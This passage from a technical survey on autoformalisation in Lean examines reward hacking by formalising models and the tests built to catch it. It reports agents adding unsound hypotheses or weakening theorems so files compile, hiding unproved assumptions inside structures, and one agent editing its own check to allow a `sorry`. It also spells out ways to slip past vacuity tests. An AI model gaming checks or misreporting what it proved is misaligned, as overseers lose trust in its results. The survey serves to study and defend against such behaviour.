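Each part requires success in the earlier ones. An empty specification such as `ensures true` would earn 0.50 because it compiles and verifies, even though it rules out nothing. A serious specification that compiles but fails verification would earn only 0.20.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one empty specification and seven serious ones that fail. The empty specification then has an advantage of about +2.5 and each serious one about −0.35. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO's scaling removes the size of the gap between rewards. Training would therefore push the model strongly towards empty specifications, although a good specification could earn 1.0. Empty specifications are a local optimum because small improvements to a failing specification earn nothing until it verifies, so training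 does little to move the model away from them.

*SpecRL* gives an empty specification a total reward of 0. Its advantage is then −2.5, and each serious attempt in the same group gets +0.35. The total reward is also 0 if the model changes the program or inserts an `assume` statement, which tells the verifier to accept something without proof.

Such groups are probably common on hard programs. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model produced at least one answer that passed verification in eight attempts for only 11% of programs in the main test set. The training programs were shorter, so the share was probably higher for them.

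#### Testing for weak specifications

The ban handles empty specifications, and the last part of the reward handles weak ones. To build the tests, the software runs the original program on several inputs and records the results. A language model then proposes wrong results for the same inputs. For the program that finds the largest number in a list, the wrong results for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 are 14, 100 and 3. A fourth test uses an empty list, with 99 as the wrong result instead of the program's −1.

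A specification might cover only non-empty lists and require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. It would reject only the 3 and earn a total reward of 0.625 if it verified. Also requiring that the result come from the list would rule out 14 and 100 and raise the reward to 0.875. Neither specification is empty, so the ban alone would not distinguish between them.

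The paper reports separate training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. The table shows results for one attempt per program on the main test set.

| Training | Specifications that verify | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without the tests for wrong results | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
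| Without the reward for verification | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |

Without the reward for verification, the model wrote specifications that rejected many wrong results but that the verifier couldn't prove. In the extreme case, a specification that no result can satisfy would reject every wrong result but also the right one. The corresponding mistake in the odd-number theorem is to replace 8 with 16.

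With the full reward, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's specifications that verified rose from about 5.4% to 10.4%. The share of wrong results that the specifications rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%.

None of these runs removes the zero reward for empty specifications, so we can't attribute the gains to that rule. The run without the tests comes closest to showing what a ban can do without a measure of strength. Its specifications rejected slightly more wrong results than before training, whereas those in *Re:Form* became weaker when the model was trained on verification alone. But the two studies measure strength differently, and *SpecRL*'s measure also gives credit to specifications that don't verify, so the comparison is only suggestive.

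The ban would transfer easily to autoformalisation. A developer could give zero reward to any theorem whose conclusion is `True`, regardless of the judge's score. The tests for wrong results are harder to transfer because they run a program to find the right result, and an English theorem doesn't come with such a program.

### Instructions to formalising agents

Researchers can also give these rules to the model that writes the statement. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to formalise results about numerical algorithms. Without explicit rules, Claude tried to get the files to compile by adding unsound hypotheses to theorems or assuming inequalities that it should have proved.

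The team then banned weakened, vacuous and tautological statements, along with added hypotheses. It also told the agents what to do when they got stuck: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." For the odd-number theorem, this means leaving "8 divides n² − 1" unproved instead of proving "4 divides n² − 1".

Tekriwal and colleagues report that Claude performed well with these rules. In one project, it proved 8 of 11 lemmas and theorems and stated the other three faithfully, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. This fits the instruction, but the team didn't run a controlled comparison or count unfaithful statements with and without the rules.

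Codex broke the rule at least once. When it couldn't prove Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, it switched to the one-variable version. After the researchers reminded it of the instruction, it restored the full theorem and left it unproved. Aristotle then proved the full theorem in under 12 minutes. Keeping the one-variable version would have hidden the fact that a stronger prover could prove the full theorem.

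The rules didn't prevent errors that the agent failed to recognise. In another project, Claude stated results about real matrices first for a more abstract kind of object and then for complex matrices. Experts had to point out the mismatch both times. A ban on dishonest theorems does little to prevent unintentional mistakes, but a more specific instruction may help. Jana and colleagues tell their agent to decide at the start whether a statement is about natural numbers, integers, rationals or reals. That choice matters for the odd-number theorem, which becomes trivial if n is real.

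The prompt also requires the agent to use Mathlib's name for a concept if one exists. The agent must write `Odd n`, and n = 2k + 1 for some integer k counts as a different statement, even though the two are equivalent. The rule makes statements easier to compare, but it rejects some faithful ones. It also doesn't stop an agent from defining its own `Odd`.

#### When the source is wrong

A strict ban on added hypotheses can block corrections to mistakes in the source. Suppose a paper states that 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n, omitting the condition that n is odd. The literal translation is false. Adding `Odd n` corrects it, but a judge that compares its conditions with those in the source would have to reject the correction.

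*PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that leaves such decisions to the author whose paper is being formalised. The system stops and asks whenever a statement has more than one reading, and presents each repair as a proposal that the author can decline. This allows justified changes without letting the agent choose which ones are justified. This approach isn't practical for a training run with thousands of statements, whose authors aren't available to answer questions.

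In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide prompts for formalising papers of up to 150 pages, but they still expect authors to check that the compiled theorem is the intended one. To practise this check, their group asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to find the error. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation for checking formalisations of his own papers.

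#### Instructions that the reward contradicts

Instructions to a policy can lose their effect during training. FormaRL prompted its policy to translate each problem into a single Lean theorem and to concentrate on the translation. When Huang and colleagues rewarded only compilation, following these instructions earned no extra reward. The policy ended up writing `False` for every problem, even though the instructions stayed in the prompt throughout.

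The advice to prefer a faithful `sorry` would also conflict with the reward under C · S · P, which gives nothing for an unproved statement. It doesn't conflict with C · S, where every statement ends in `sorry` anyway. Tekriwal and colleagues' experience with prompted agents therefore doesn't show that the same instructions would restrain a model trained to produce proofs.

### Listed forms and general instructions

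The next table shows how three kinds of rule apply to the unfaithful versions of the odd-number theorem. The first bans two specific forms, a conclusion of `True` and a hypothesis of `False`. The second allows one theorem and no other declarations. The third requires the judge to compare all conditions and conclusions.

| Version | Two banned forms | One theorem only | General instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
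| Smaller conclusion | Passes | Passes | Forbidden, but the judge must notice one digit |
| Added hypothesis | Passes | Passes | Forbidden |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Passes | Passes | Forbidden |
| Conclusion assumed | Passes | Passes | Forbidden |
| Conclusion of `True` | Blocked | Passes | Forbidden |
| Redefined term | Passes | Blocked | Forbidden, but the judge must see the definition |

"Blocked" means that a program rejects the statement every time. "Forbidden" means only that the judge should reject it.

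The version with contradictory hypotheses gets past the list because neither `Odd n` nor `Even n` is literally `False`. A developer could add that pair to the list, but there are endless others. For example, changing the added hypothesis `4 ∣ n - 1` to `4 ∣ n - 2` makes n even, which contradicts `Odd n`.

A conclusion of `True` has just as many substitutes. The simplest is `n = n`, which a longer list of banned forms could include. Another is `8 ∣ 8 * (n ^ 2 - 1)`, which holds for every integer but looks much like the real conclusion. *SpecRL*'s ban has the same limit if it recognises only forms like the two it names. In that case, the specification `ensures m == m` would verify and earn 0.50 without constraining the result m.

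The general instruction covers all of these, but it works only if the judge recognises them. GPT-5.5 caught all 20 impossible hypotheses that Mei and Douglas planted in their test set, so a strong judge can often detect a contradiction that isn't on any list. GPT-5.5 missed 18% of the natural errors in the same set, although not all of those were trivial or weakened statements.

Using both kinds of rule makes sense, since a ban on `True` takes almost no effort to enforce and doesn't depend on the judge. But the ban may not reduce reward hacking for long. When Lyu and colleagues masked the pattern a policy had been exploiting, another took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. If a formaliser moved from `True` to `8 ∣ 8 * (n ^ 2 - 1)` in the same way, the ban would have made its empty statements harder to find.

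## Mechanical tests for empty statements

A list of banned forms can miss an empty conclusion such as `8 ∣ 8 * (n ^ 2 - 1)`, which Lean can prove immediately without using the hypothesis that n is odd. A program can detect this by attempting the proof. Several tests of this kind try to prove a statement, refute it or evaluate it at sample points. They don't rely on a model's verdict, and one of them caught a vacuous statement that every judge had accepted, but they rarely catch weakened statements.

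### Trying simple tactics

A tactic is a command for building all or part of a proof in Lean. A program tests whether a statement is trivial by replacing `sorry` with one simple tactic at a time. It flags the statement if Lean accepts any of these proofs.

Mei and Douglas use tactics such as `rfl`, which proves equations whose two sides are equal by definition, and `simp`, which simplifies the conclusion with rules from the library. A natural addition is `assumption`, which checks whether the conclusion is already among the hypotheses.

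For the odd-number theorem, `simp` proves the version whose conclusion is `True`, and `assumption` proves the version that assumes its own conclusion. None of the three tactics proves the faithful version. Used on their own, `rfl` and `simp` ignore the hypotheses, and "8 divides n² − 1" is false for n = 2. For the same reason, they do not prove the version with contradictory hypotheses. They do not prove the version that redefines `Odd` either, unless the program replaces `Odd n` with its local definition, n = 1, and lets `simp` use that equation to reduce the conclusion to "8 divides 0".

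*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The paper's system, FormalFlow, coordinated AI agents that formalised a hundred-page proof in quantum complexity theory. One step of the proof shows that a sum over the edges of a graph equals a certain matrix expression. An early draft defined the sum as that expression, so the equation held by definition.

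### Looking for a contradiction

The next test ignores the conclusion and asks Lean to derive `False` from the hypotheses. If Lean succeeds, the hypotheses can't all be true and the statement is vacuous. For the version that assumes n is both odd and even, a successful attempt looks like this:

```
example (n : ℤ) (h₁ : Odd n) (h₂ : Even n) : False := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h₁
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := h₂
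  omega
```

The two `obtain` lines unpack the definitions of `Odd` and `Even` into n = 2a + 1 and n = b + b. The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers, then finds the contradiction. Without those lines, `omega` would fail because it doesn't unfold the two definitions itself. The test can't flag any of the other versions in the first section, since n = 1 satisfies all their hypotheses.

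*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) includes a similar test, based on `omega` and `simp`, in a set of automatic checkers for Lean benchmarks. It also describes a defect in an early version of CombiBench that shows how hard a contradiction can be to find. The affected problem, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b. Its smallest period, N, is greater than 2ⁿ. The formal version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no N′ below N is a period.

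The mistake is that N′ can be 0. Every word has period 0 in Lean, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. Since N is greater than 0, the hypotheses require that 0 isn't a period, which is impossible. A model derived `False` from this contradiction and completed the proof of the olympiad problem in a few lines without solving it. Restricting N′ to values above 0 fixes the statement.

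Each step of that proof is easy, but a program must first pick N′ = 0 as the value to try. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that finding such defects takes careful human review or an attempt to prove the statement.

### Replacing the conclusion

If a prover has already found a proof, a program can check whether the proof depends on a contradiction. Mei and Douglas do this in four steps:

1. Take a statement with a finished proof.
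2. Declare a new proposition, `VacQ`, about which Lean knows nothing.
3. Replace the conclusion with `VacQ`, but keep the hypotheses and the proof.
4. Compile the file again, and flag the statement if Lean accepts it.

A proof that still works after the conclusion is replaced can't have used anything about the original conclusion. It most likely derived `False` from the hypotheses. Mei and Douglas call such a proof goal-independent.

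The test's result depends on the proof as well as the statement. If a prover proves the version with `Odd n` and `Even n` using the three lines in the code above, the test flags the statement, because those lines prove any conclusion. But the prover could instead use Mathlib's theorem `Int.eight_dvd_sq_sub_one_of_odd`, which needs only `Odd n`. That proof doesn't establish `VacQ`, so the same vacuous statement would pass.

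The table shows what the three tests do with each version of the theorem. The simple tactics are `rfl`, `simp` and `assumption`.

| Version | Simple tactics | Contradiction | Replaced conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Smaller conclusion | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Added hypothesis | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Contradictory hypotheses | Passes | Flagged | Depends on the proof |
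| Conclusion assumed | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Conclusion of `True` | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Redefined term | Flagged if the test unfolds `Odd` | Passes | Passes |

Together the tests can catch all four trivial versions. Neither of the weakened versions fails any of them.

#### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

Mei and Douglas's best example comes from their formalisation of a reference work on special functions. The Fresnel integral C(z) has infinitely many zeros in the first quadrant. The source lists them in order of increasing absolute value and gives approximate formulas for their positions. The Lean version instead assumed a sequence that contains all of these zeros and whose real parts keep increasing.

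No such sequence exists. Zeros far from the origin have imaginary parts close to 0. By mirror symmetry, if x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix. The first quadrant therefore contains zeros with real parts as small as you like. Whichever zero comes first in the sequence, another has a smaller real part and can't come after it.

The statement has "real part" in place of "absolute value", and this single error makes the theorem vacuous. Lean accepted the proof, and every LLM judge in the comparison accepted the statement as a correct translation. Only the test with the replaced conclusion flagged it. A quick search with `omega` or `simp` would probably not have found the contradiction, because it depends on where the zeros lie.

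However, this isn't independent evidence that the test works, because Mei and Douglas had first found the contradiction by reviewing the proof and built the test in response.

The vacuity check did much worse on their planted errors. It combines the simple tactics with the replaced conclusion, and it flagged none of the 20 statements with impossible hypotheses, all of which GPT-5.5 had caught. The planted statements may have had no finished proofs to test, or the original proofs may still have worked without using the new hypotheses, as Mathlib's theorem does in the odd-number example.

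### Testing whether a statement is false

The remaining tests check for false statements. For a formula about special functions, Mei and Douglas's program translates both sides into calls to a numerical library, picks points that satisfy the hypotheses and compares the values at those points. For approximate formulas, it checks a ratio or a rate instead. If the odd-number theorem had 16 in place of 8, a test of this kind would find the error at n = 3.

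The numerical check also found errors in the reference work. One formula equated a sum with the function θ₄ instead of θ₂. At one test point the sum was 1.5982, which agreed with θ₂ to about 25 decimal places, while θ₄ was 0.3972. The editors confirmed the misprint.

In another case, the source claimed that a single constant C bounds the error of certain approximations to a function f. The judges accepted the Lean translation because it was faithful. The numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ. With this f, the claim for one of the approximations becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², so C must be at least 1/|z|, which grows without bound as z approaches 0.

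On the part of the test set with planted errors, past mistakes and misprints, the numerical check flagged 122 of 184 wrong statements. It flagged none of the 87 comparison statements, nearly all of which were correct. The vacuity check flagged 2 of the 184. Neither check caught the impossible hypotheses, and the numerical check cannot catch them because no point satisfies them.

#### Searching for a proof of the negation

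Provers can also refute statements that don't involve numbers. In *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), the system looked for proofs of each formalised statement and its negation at the same time, mainly to save computing time. At least 20% of the statements were wrong even after filtering, and the prover would otherwise have kept trying to prove them. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the same idea to sort statements into proved, refuted and inconclusive, with two attempts by a 7-billion-parameter prover.

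Whether a negation test can detect a vacuous statement depends on what it negates. DeepSeek-Prover keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. From `Odd n` and `Even n`, a prover can derive both "8 divides n² − 1" and "8 doesn't divide n² − 1", and finding both proofs would reveal that the hypotheses contradict each other. FaithformBench negates the whole theorem, including its "for all n". A vacuous theorem is true, so a prover can't prove this negation, and the test counts the theorem as proved if the prover finds a proof of the original.

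Some logic puzzles allow a more complete check. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) presents a system that translates a puzzle into a program for a solver, which then tests every candidate answer. The system discards a translation as contradictory if no answer fits and as ambiguous if several do. This works because each puzzle, unlike a theorem in Lean, has a short list of answers, exactly one of which is right.

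#### False statements in ProofNet

*Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) audited 367 human-written statements from ProofNet using provability checks in Lean, an LLM judge and human review. It found 104 false statements (28%) and another 100 (27%) that weren't false but didn't match their sources. In total, 56% were unfaithful, well above the 38.5% that ReForm's annotators found, so experts evidently differ on how strict to be.

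A perfect test for falsehood would therefore have caught only about half of the unfaithful statements. Mei and Douglas, who used the same labels, list 55 of the 204 as weaker than the source. *Ground False* also applied its procedure to six other benchmarks, where the unfaithful share ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%.

Checks on the proof alone reveal even less about the statement. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs from two provers and found no `sorry` or unexpected axioms. But an automatic similarity score suggested that 15.2% of the statements in one of the sets didn't match their sources.

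### Suspicious patterns

Searching the text for signs of an empty statement takes even less compute. *Lean-GAP* (Lee et al.) defines eleven suspicious patterns, which a program finds with text searches and a few simple queries on the parsed code. The paper counts them in 16,220 declarations that five models wrote for exercises in graduate algebra.

| Pattern | What the program looks for | Occurrences |
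|---|---|---|
| C1 | A conclusion of `True` | 105 |
| C2 | The answer left as a free parameter, as in `M ∈ B ↔ answer` | 1 |
| C3 | Leftover text such as `some_condition` | 6 |
| C4 | A hypothesis of `True` | 10 |
| C5 | A conclusion of `True` with a finished proof | 42 |
| C6 | A concept defined as `True` | 14 |
| C7 | An existential with no real condition, such as `∃ x, True` or `∃ x, x = x` | 155 |
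| C8 | A conclusion of the form "P or not P" | 1 |
| C9 | A definition with `sorry` as its content | 20 |
| C10 and C11 | `sorry` inside the statement itself | 5 |

Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 4.6% of declarations matched at least one pattern. Unconstrained existentials were the most common pattern, making up 66 of the 76 occurrences for Goedel-Formalizer and 54 of the 93 for GPT-5. For the weakest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, most occurrences had `True` as the conclusion.

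Replacing a hypothesis with `True` usually strengthens a statement rather than making it empty, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a weakening. Replacing `Odd n` with `True` in the example would mean that 8 divides n² − 1 for every integer n, which is false.

The patterns miss a large share of the bad statements. The LLM judge in the same study rated 20.2% of the weakest model's files as vacuous, but only 4.6% of that model's declarations matched a pattern. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since a file can contain several declarations. The judge also marked 189 of GPT-5's 1,808 files as having too weak a conclusion, an error that no pattern covers. The patterns catch only one of the six unfaithful versions of the odd-number theorem, the one whose conclusion is `True`. The redefined `Odd` doesn't match C6 because it is defined as n = 1 instead of `True`.

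#### Risky operations

The checkers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues built combine pattern searches with small proofs. One checker looks for subtractions a − b of natural numbers and tries to prove from the context that b is at most a. If it can't, it issues a warning, because the result might be cut off at 0. This checker would have flagged the fake Goldbach statement, which contains (p + q) − n, since nothing in it guarantees that n is at most p + q. Other checkers do the same for division by zero, square roots of negative numbers and logarithms.

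The team ran the checkers on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many repeats. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a proof or other certificate that something was wrong. Half of the 398 were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and 79 were counterexamples. Most of the other findings were warnings that someone still has to assess. In a sample of 55 warnings that the team labelled by hand, 42 were real problems.

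### False alarms

Mei and Douglas had experts review the flags their checks raised on three datasets. The table gives the number of false alarms out of all flags. A flag counts as right if the dataset already labelled the statement incorrect. The semantic check combines an LLM judge with back-translation. RLM25 is the collection of human-written statements from research projects.

| Check | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet | RLM25 |
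|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0 of 76 | 0 of 85 | 4 of 12 |
| Vacuity | 10 of 23 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
| Semantic | 25 of 151 | 17 of 203 | 143 of 367 |

The numerical check was by far the most reliable. Its four false alarms came from errors in connecting it to one project's data structures. On *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 41 statements that the dataset labelled correct, and all 41 had defects, mostly in the English source.

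Of the 39 vacuity flags, 21 were false alarms. The first two datasets contain no proofs, so the check could only try simple tactics there. A simple tactic can also prove a faithful statement if the source is easy. One miniF2F problem defines a ∗ b as aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. One formal version is `2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100`, which `simp` proves by doing the arithmetic. The formaliser has skipped the definition of ∗, but the original exercise is hardly more than that calculation.

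The vacuity check found only five defects in statements that were labelled correct or, in RLM25, unlabelled. People wrote or selected most of the statements in these datasets with some care, so the check might find more defects in the output of a policy that had learned to write trivial statements.

### What passes every test

A statement that covers too few cases can pass all of these tests. For example, the version of the odd-number theorem that also assumes 4 divides n − 1 is true, its hypotheses hold for n = 1, and its proof uses the conclusion. A numerical test would only use values that satisfy the hypotheses, such as 1, 5 and 9, and 8 divides n² − 1 for all of them. A program could detect that 3 and 7 are missing only if it had information about which numbers the English sentence covers. Mei and Douglas describe formal statements with a narrower domain than the source as a common failure.

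The version with the smaller conclusion passes too, but a stronger set of tactics could catch it. If a program replaces n with 2k + 1 and expands the square, the conclusion becomes "4 divides 4k² + 4k", which `omega` can prove. It can't prove the same claim with 8, because it treats k² as an unrelated number. This test therefore separates the weakened version from the faithful one, but it would also flag a faithful translation of an exercise that asks about 4. If the program could also search Mathlib for a ready-made proof, it would flag the original theorem as well. An easy proof is therefore weak evidence of a bad translation unless we know how easy the statement should be to prove.

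Failing to find a contradiction in the hypotheses also doesn't prove that there isn't one, and no program can decide whether there is one for every set of hypotheses in Lean. A developer could instead ask for an example that satisfies the hypotheses, which Lean can check. For the odd-number theorem, n = 1 is enough. For the Fresnel theorem, the example would have to be a sequence of all the zeros with a proof of its properties, which may be harder to produce than a proof of the theorem.

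### Using the tests in a reward

The rewards that Huang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used for autoformalisation contain only the compiler and LLM judges. A developer could add a factor V(y) that is 0 if a mechanical test flags the statement and 1 otherwise:

r(x, y) = C(y) · S(x, y) · V(y).

Text patterns, simple tactics and a short search for contradictions are practical to run during training because they add only a little computation in Lean. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check made no paid model calls. Their numerical check cost about 20 cents and took about 77 seconds per statement, compared with 3.6 cents and 13.5 seconds for a verdict from GPT-5.5. Running the numerical check on the roughly 10,300 statements in FormaRL's small run would cost about $2,100 and take about 220 hours of processing, though many checks could run in parallel. The check averaged between two and three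 model calls per statement, so it evidently relies partly on a model. It applies only to statements that a program can evaluate, which excludes most of abstract algebra.

The test with the replaced conclusion needs a finished proof, so it doesn't fit a reward of C · S, where every statement ends in `sorry`. It fits well if the reward already includes a prover, since compiling the proof a second time takes almost no extra compute. The test targets only contradictions that the proof uses, which is appropriate because an unused contradiction didn't make the theorem any easier to prove.

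False alarms would reduce the reward only slightly. On *Beyond Compilation*, the vacuity check wrongly flagged 10 of the 245 statements labelled correct, or 4%, while GPT-5.5 flagged 11% of them. But the false alarms would fall mainly on easy exercises, and a policy might learn to phrase these in a needlessly complicated way so that `simp` no longer proves them.

#### Learning around the tests

Like the compiler check, V(y) depends only on the formal statement, so it can't replace the judge. When FormaRL's reward had no judge, its policy wrote `False`. The tests for triviality would not have stopped this, because simple tactics can't prove `False` and it has no hypotheses to contradict each other. A search for a proof of the negation would have stopped it, but the policy could then have written "there are infinitely many primes" for every problem. That statement passes every test here, so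 only the judge could reject it.

With a judge in place, adding V(y) reduces the exposure of the flagged patterns to zero but doesn't change the exposure of weakened statements. A policy that had been exploiting a conclusion of `True` could switch to another pattern, as in Lyu and colleagues' masked runs, and weakened statements are already common in the output of most formalisers.

A policy could also keep a trivial statement and move the trivial part somewhere else. This version assumes its own conclusion, but inside a structure, which is Lean's way of bundling several items into one object:

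```
structure OddSquare where
  n : ℤ
  odd : Odd n
  key : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1

theorem odd_sq (s : OddSquare) : 8 ∣ s.n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

The proof is just `exact s.key`. But `assumption` doesn't look inside `s`, the hypotheses don't contradict each other, and the proof doesn't establish `VacQ`, so the statement passes all three tests. A rule against extra declarations would block it, but such rules have drawbacks in advanced mathematics.

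A prover can get past the test that replaces the conclusion by adding one line. It can use the contradiction to prove an intermediate claim identical to the conclusion and then cite that claim, rather than stopping once it derives `False`. The citation fails when `VacQ` replaces the conclusion, so the test, as Mei and Douglas describe it, does not flag the statement. Provers often write proofs in this style, so this could happen without any pressure from training.

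In the early weeks of FormalFlow, prompted agents sometimes assumed what they were supposed to prove. One lemma was meant to construct a measurement, but its first version took the measurement's existence and main properties as hypotheses. Lu, Deng and colleagues responded with two scanners. One flags hypotheses that share too many terms with the conclusion. The other flags names that agents tended to give to unproved assumptions, such as "Bridge" and "Package".

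When the team later ran the final name scanner on old versions of the code, it flagged 63 declarations in the version from 6 May 2026 and none from 11 May onwards, the day the scanner became a compulsory check. Agents could have produced the same drop by renaming declarations, so the count alone doesn't show that they fixed the statements. There is good evidence that they did, because the number of openly unfinished proofs rose from one to ten as agents restored the original statements, and the agents then completed all ten. An expert also audited the final theorems.

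The team also found that agents stored unproved assumptions inside structures, where scanners that check only the theorem miss them. In response, the team made a rule that human maintainers accept a new structure only if the code shows how to construct it, uses it to prove a required step, or comes with a record of what remains to be proved. Once, an agent changed the check itself to allow a `sorry` behind one of the main theorems, and the change lasted 14 minutes. In a training run, the policy must not have access to the code that computes its reward.

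Lee and colleagues found hints of how pressure from a mechanical check can affect a model's output even without training. They compared GPT-5, which had one attempt per exercise, with Codex, an agent built on GPT-5 that revised its code until Lean accepted it or it ran out of attempts.

| | GPT-5, one attempt | Codex, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with a statement that compiles | 44.1% | 95.5% |
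| Files judged faithful | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Files judged vacuous | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Files with too weak a conclusion | 10% | 17% |

Codex wrote more faithful statements than a single call to GPT-5, but its share of vacuous ones doubled and weak conclusions became more common. One explanation is that when a full statement wouldn't compile, the agent settled for a simpler one that would. This is uncertain because an uncalibrated LLM judge produced the figures, and Codex differs from a single call in other ways too. If the explanation is right, a test that rejects only the emptiest statements would still let the agent settle for a weakened one.

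## Comparing a statement with a reference or translating it back

Mechanical tests check only the formal statement, so they can't detect that "4 divides n² − 1" has replaced "8 divides n² − 1". Two other methods avoid having a judge compare English directly with Lean. One compares the new statement with a reference statement, a trusted Lean version of the same theorem. The other translates the Lean back into English and compares the result with the original sentence.

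### Deriving each statement from the other

In a two-way equivalence test, a prover tries to derive the candidate F from the reference R, and then R from F. If R is the faithful odd-number theorem and F is the version with 4, deriving F from R is easy because every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4. Deriving R from F should fail because a multiple of 4, such as 12, need not be a multiple of 8.

In practice the second derivation can succeed:

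```
theorem weak (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry

theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  exact Int.eight_dvd_sq_sub_one_of_odd h
```

The test assumes F by leaving its proof as `sorry`, and the prover then has to prove R. Here the prover takes R directly from Mathlib without using F. It could do the same if F's conclusion were `True`, so the test would accept a tautology as equivalent to a real theorem.

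Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so a test that accepts any proof of equivalence can pass a statement unrelated to the reference. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational", both of which have proofs in Mathlib. A stronger prover makes the problem worse, since it can prove more references outright. To be useful, the test has to limit which proofs count.

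### BEq and BEq+

Lean's built-in notion of sameness, definitional equality, is too strict for comparing a statement with a reference. Lean checks it by unfolding definitions and computing. For a natural number n, Lean treats n + 0 and n as the same by definition, but not 0 + n and n.

*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) loosens it slightly. Its test, BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence), first runs `exact?`, a Lean command that searches for a short proof from the library and the available hypotheses. If that fails, a 20-billion-parameter model writes proofs using only eleven simple tactics, excluding those such as `simp` and `omega` that can prove a lot on their own. A proof counts only if it uses the other statement, which rules out the shortcut above.

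In one example, the theorem is about a finite group with an even number of elements. "Even" is written as `Even (card G)` in one version and as a remainder of 0 on division by 2 in the other. BEq converts one hypothesis into the other and then applies the assumed theorem.

Experts labelled 200 pairs of model-written and reference statements from ProofNet. BEq accepted 73% of the equivalent pairs and none of the others. DeepSeek-V2.5, with 16 votes per pair, accepted 86% of the equivalent pairs, but 29% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent.

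*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents BEq+, which replaces the model with a fixed list of strategies, so it needs no GPU and its results are repeatable. BEq+ tries to match the goal's conclusion with the assumed theorem's, or to prove that theorem's conclusion as an intermediate step, and closes whatever remains with automatic tactics. On ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 labelled pairs, it accepted 48.3% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 30.9% for a version that used only `exact?`.

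#### What the false rejections cost

Both tests reject many faithful statements, and the rejection rate depends heavily on which pairs are tested. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), BEq accepted 57 of 122 equivalent pairs from miniF2F but only 8 of 49 from ProofNet.

Rejecting correct statements matters less when comparing models than when training them. *DRIFT* (2025) justifies using BEq+ by its correlation of 0.974 with human judgement, but that figure is for scores over whole benchmarks. If the test rejects half of every model's correct statements, their ranking stays the same. A training reward, however, scores individual statements, and a policy that phrases a theorem differently from the reference may never be rewarded for it. Training would then favour the reference's phrasing. *ASSESS* (2025) adds that tests based on proofs give no graded feedback when the proof fails,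 so a nearly correct statement scores 0, just as an unrelated one does.

### StepFun-Formalizer's training

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, trained formalisers with the strictest form of BEq as the reward. A statement scored 1 if `exact?` alone could derive it from the reference and the reference from it, and 0 otherwise. The reward used no LLM judge.

When added in a test on 320 statements, the 20-billion-parameter prover found only three more correct ones, took 12 minutes instead of 3, and needed eight GPUs.

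The training set contained about 5,800 problems with references that people had written or reviewed. The policy wrote 32 statements for each sampled problem. Over 450 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347, and its average score on three separate benchmarks rose from 0.258 to 0.303.

The reward and the benchmark score rose together, which is a good sign, but the reward rose by 0.115 and the benchmark score by only 0.045. The policy had already seen the same problems and references in supervised training, so it may have memorised some of them. The benchmarks also used the same equivalence test as the reward, so a flaw in that test could have raised both.

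MathForm's human evaluation provides independent evidence on the 32-billion-parameter StepFun model. Experts judged 84% of StepFun's compiled statements faithful on the easiest algebra set, a lower share than for MathForm or ReForm, which both had LLM judges in their rewards. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the reward, but these results are not evidence that training against references made the compiled statements more faithful.

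Wu and colleagues also used BEq without reference statements. They had another formaliser write 16 statements per problem, grouped the equivalent ones, and kept one from the largest group. On one benchmark, this raised that formaliser's score from 35.1% to 45.9%. The method relies on a model's errors varying more than its correct answers. If a formaliser usually drops the same awkward condition, the largest group will contain the weakened statements.

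### SemantEq's allowed steps

BEq requires a proof to use the other statement, but a prover can easily meet this rule without relying on that statement. In the odd-number example, it could mention `weak` in an unused line and then cite Mathlib as before.

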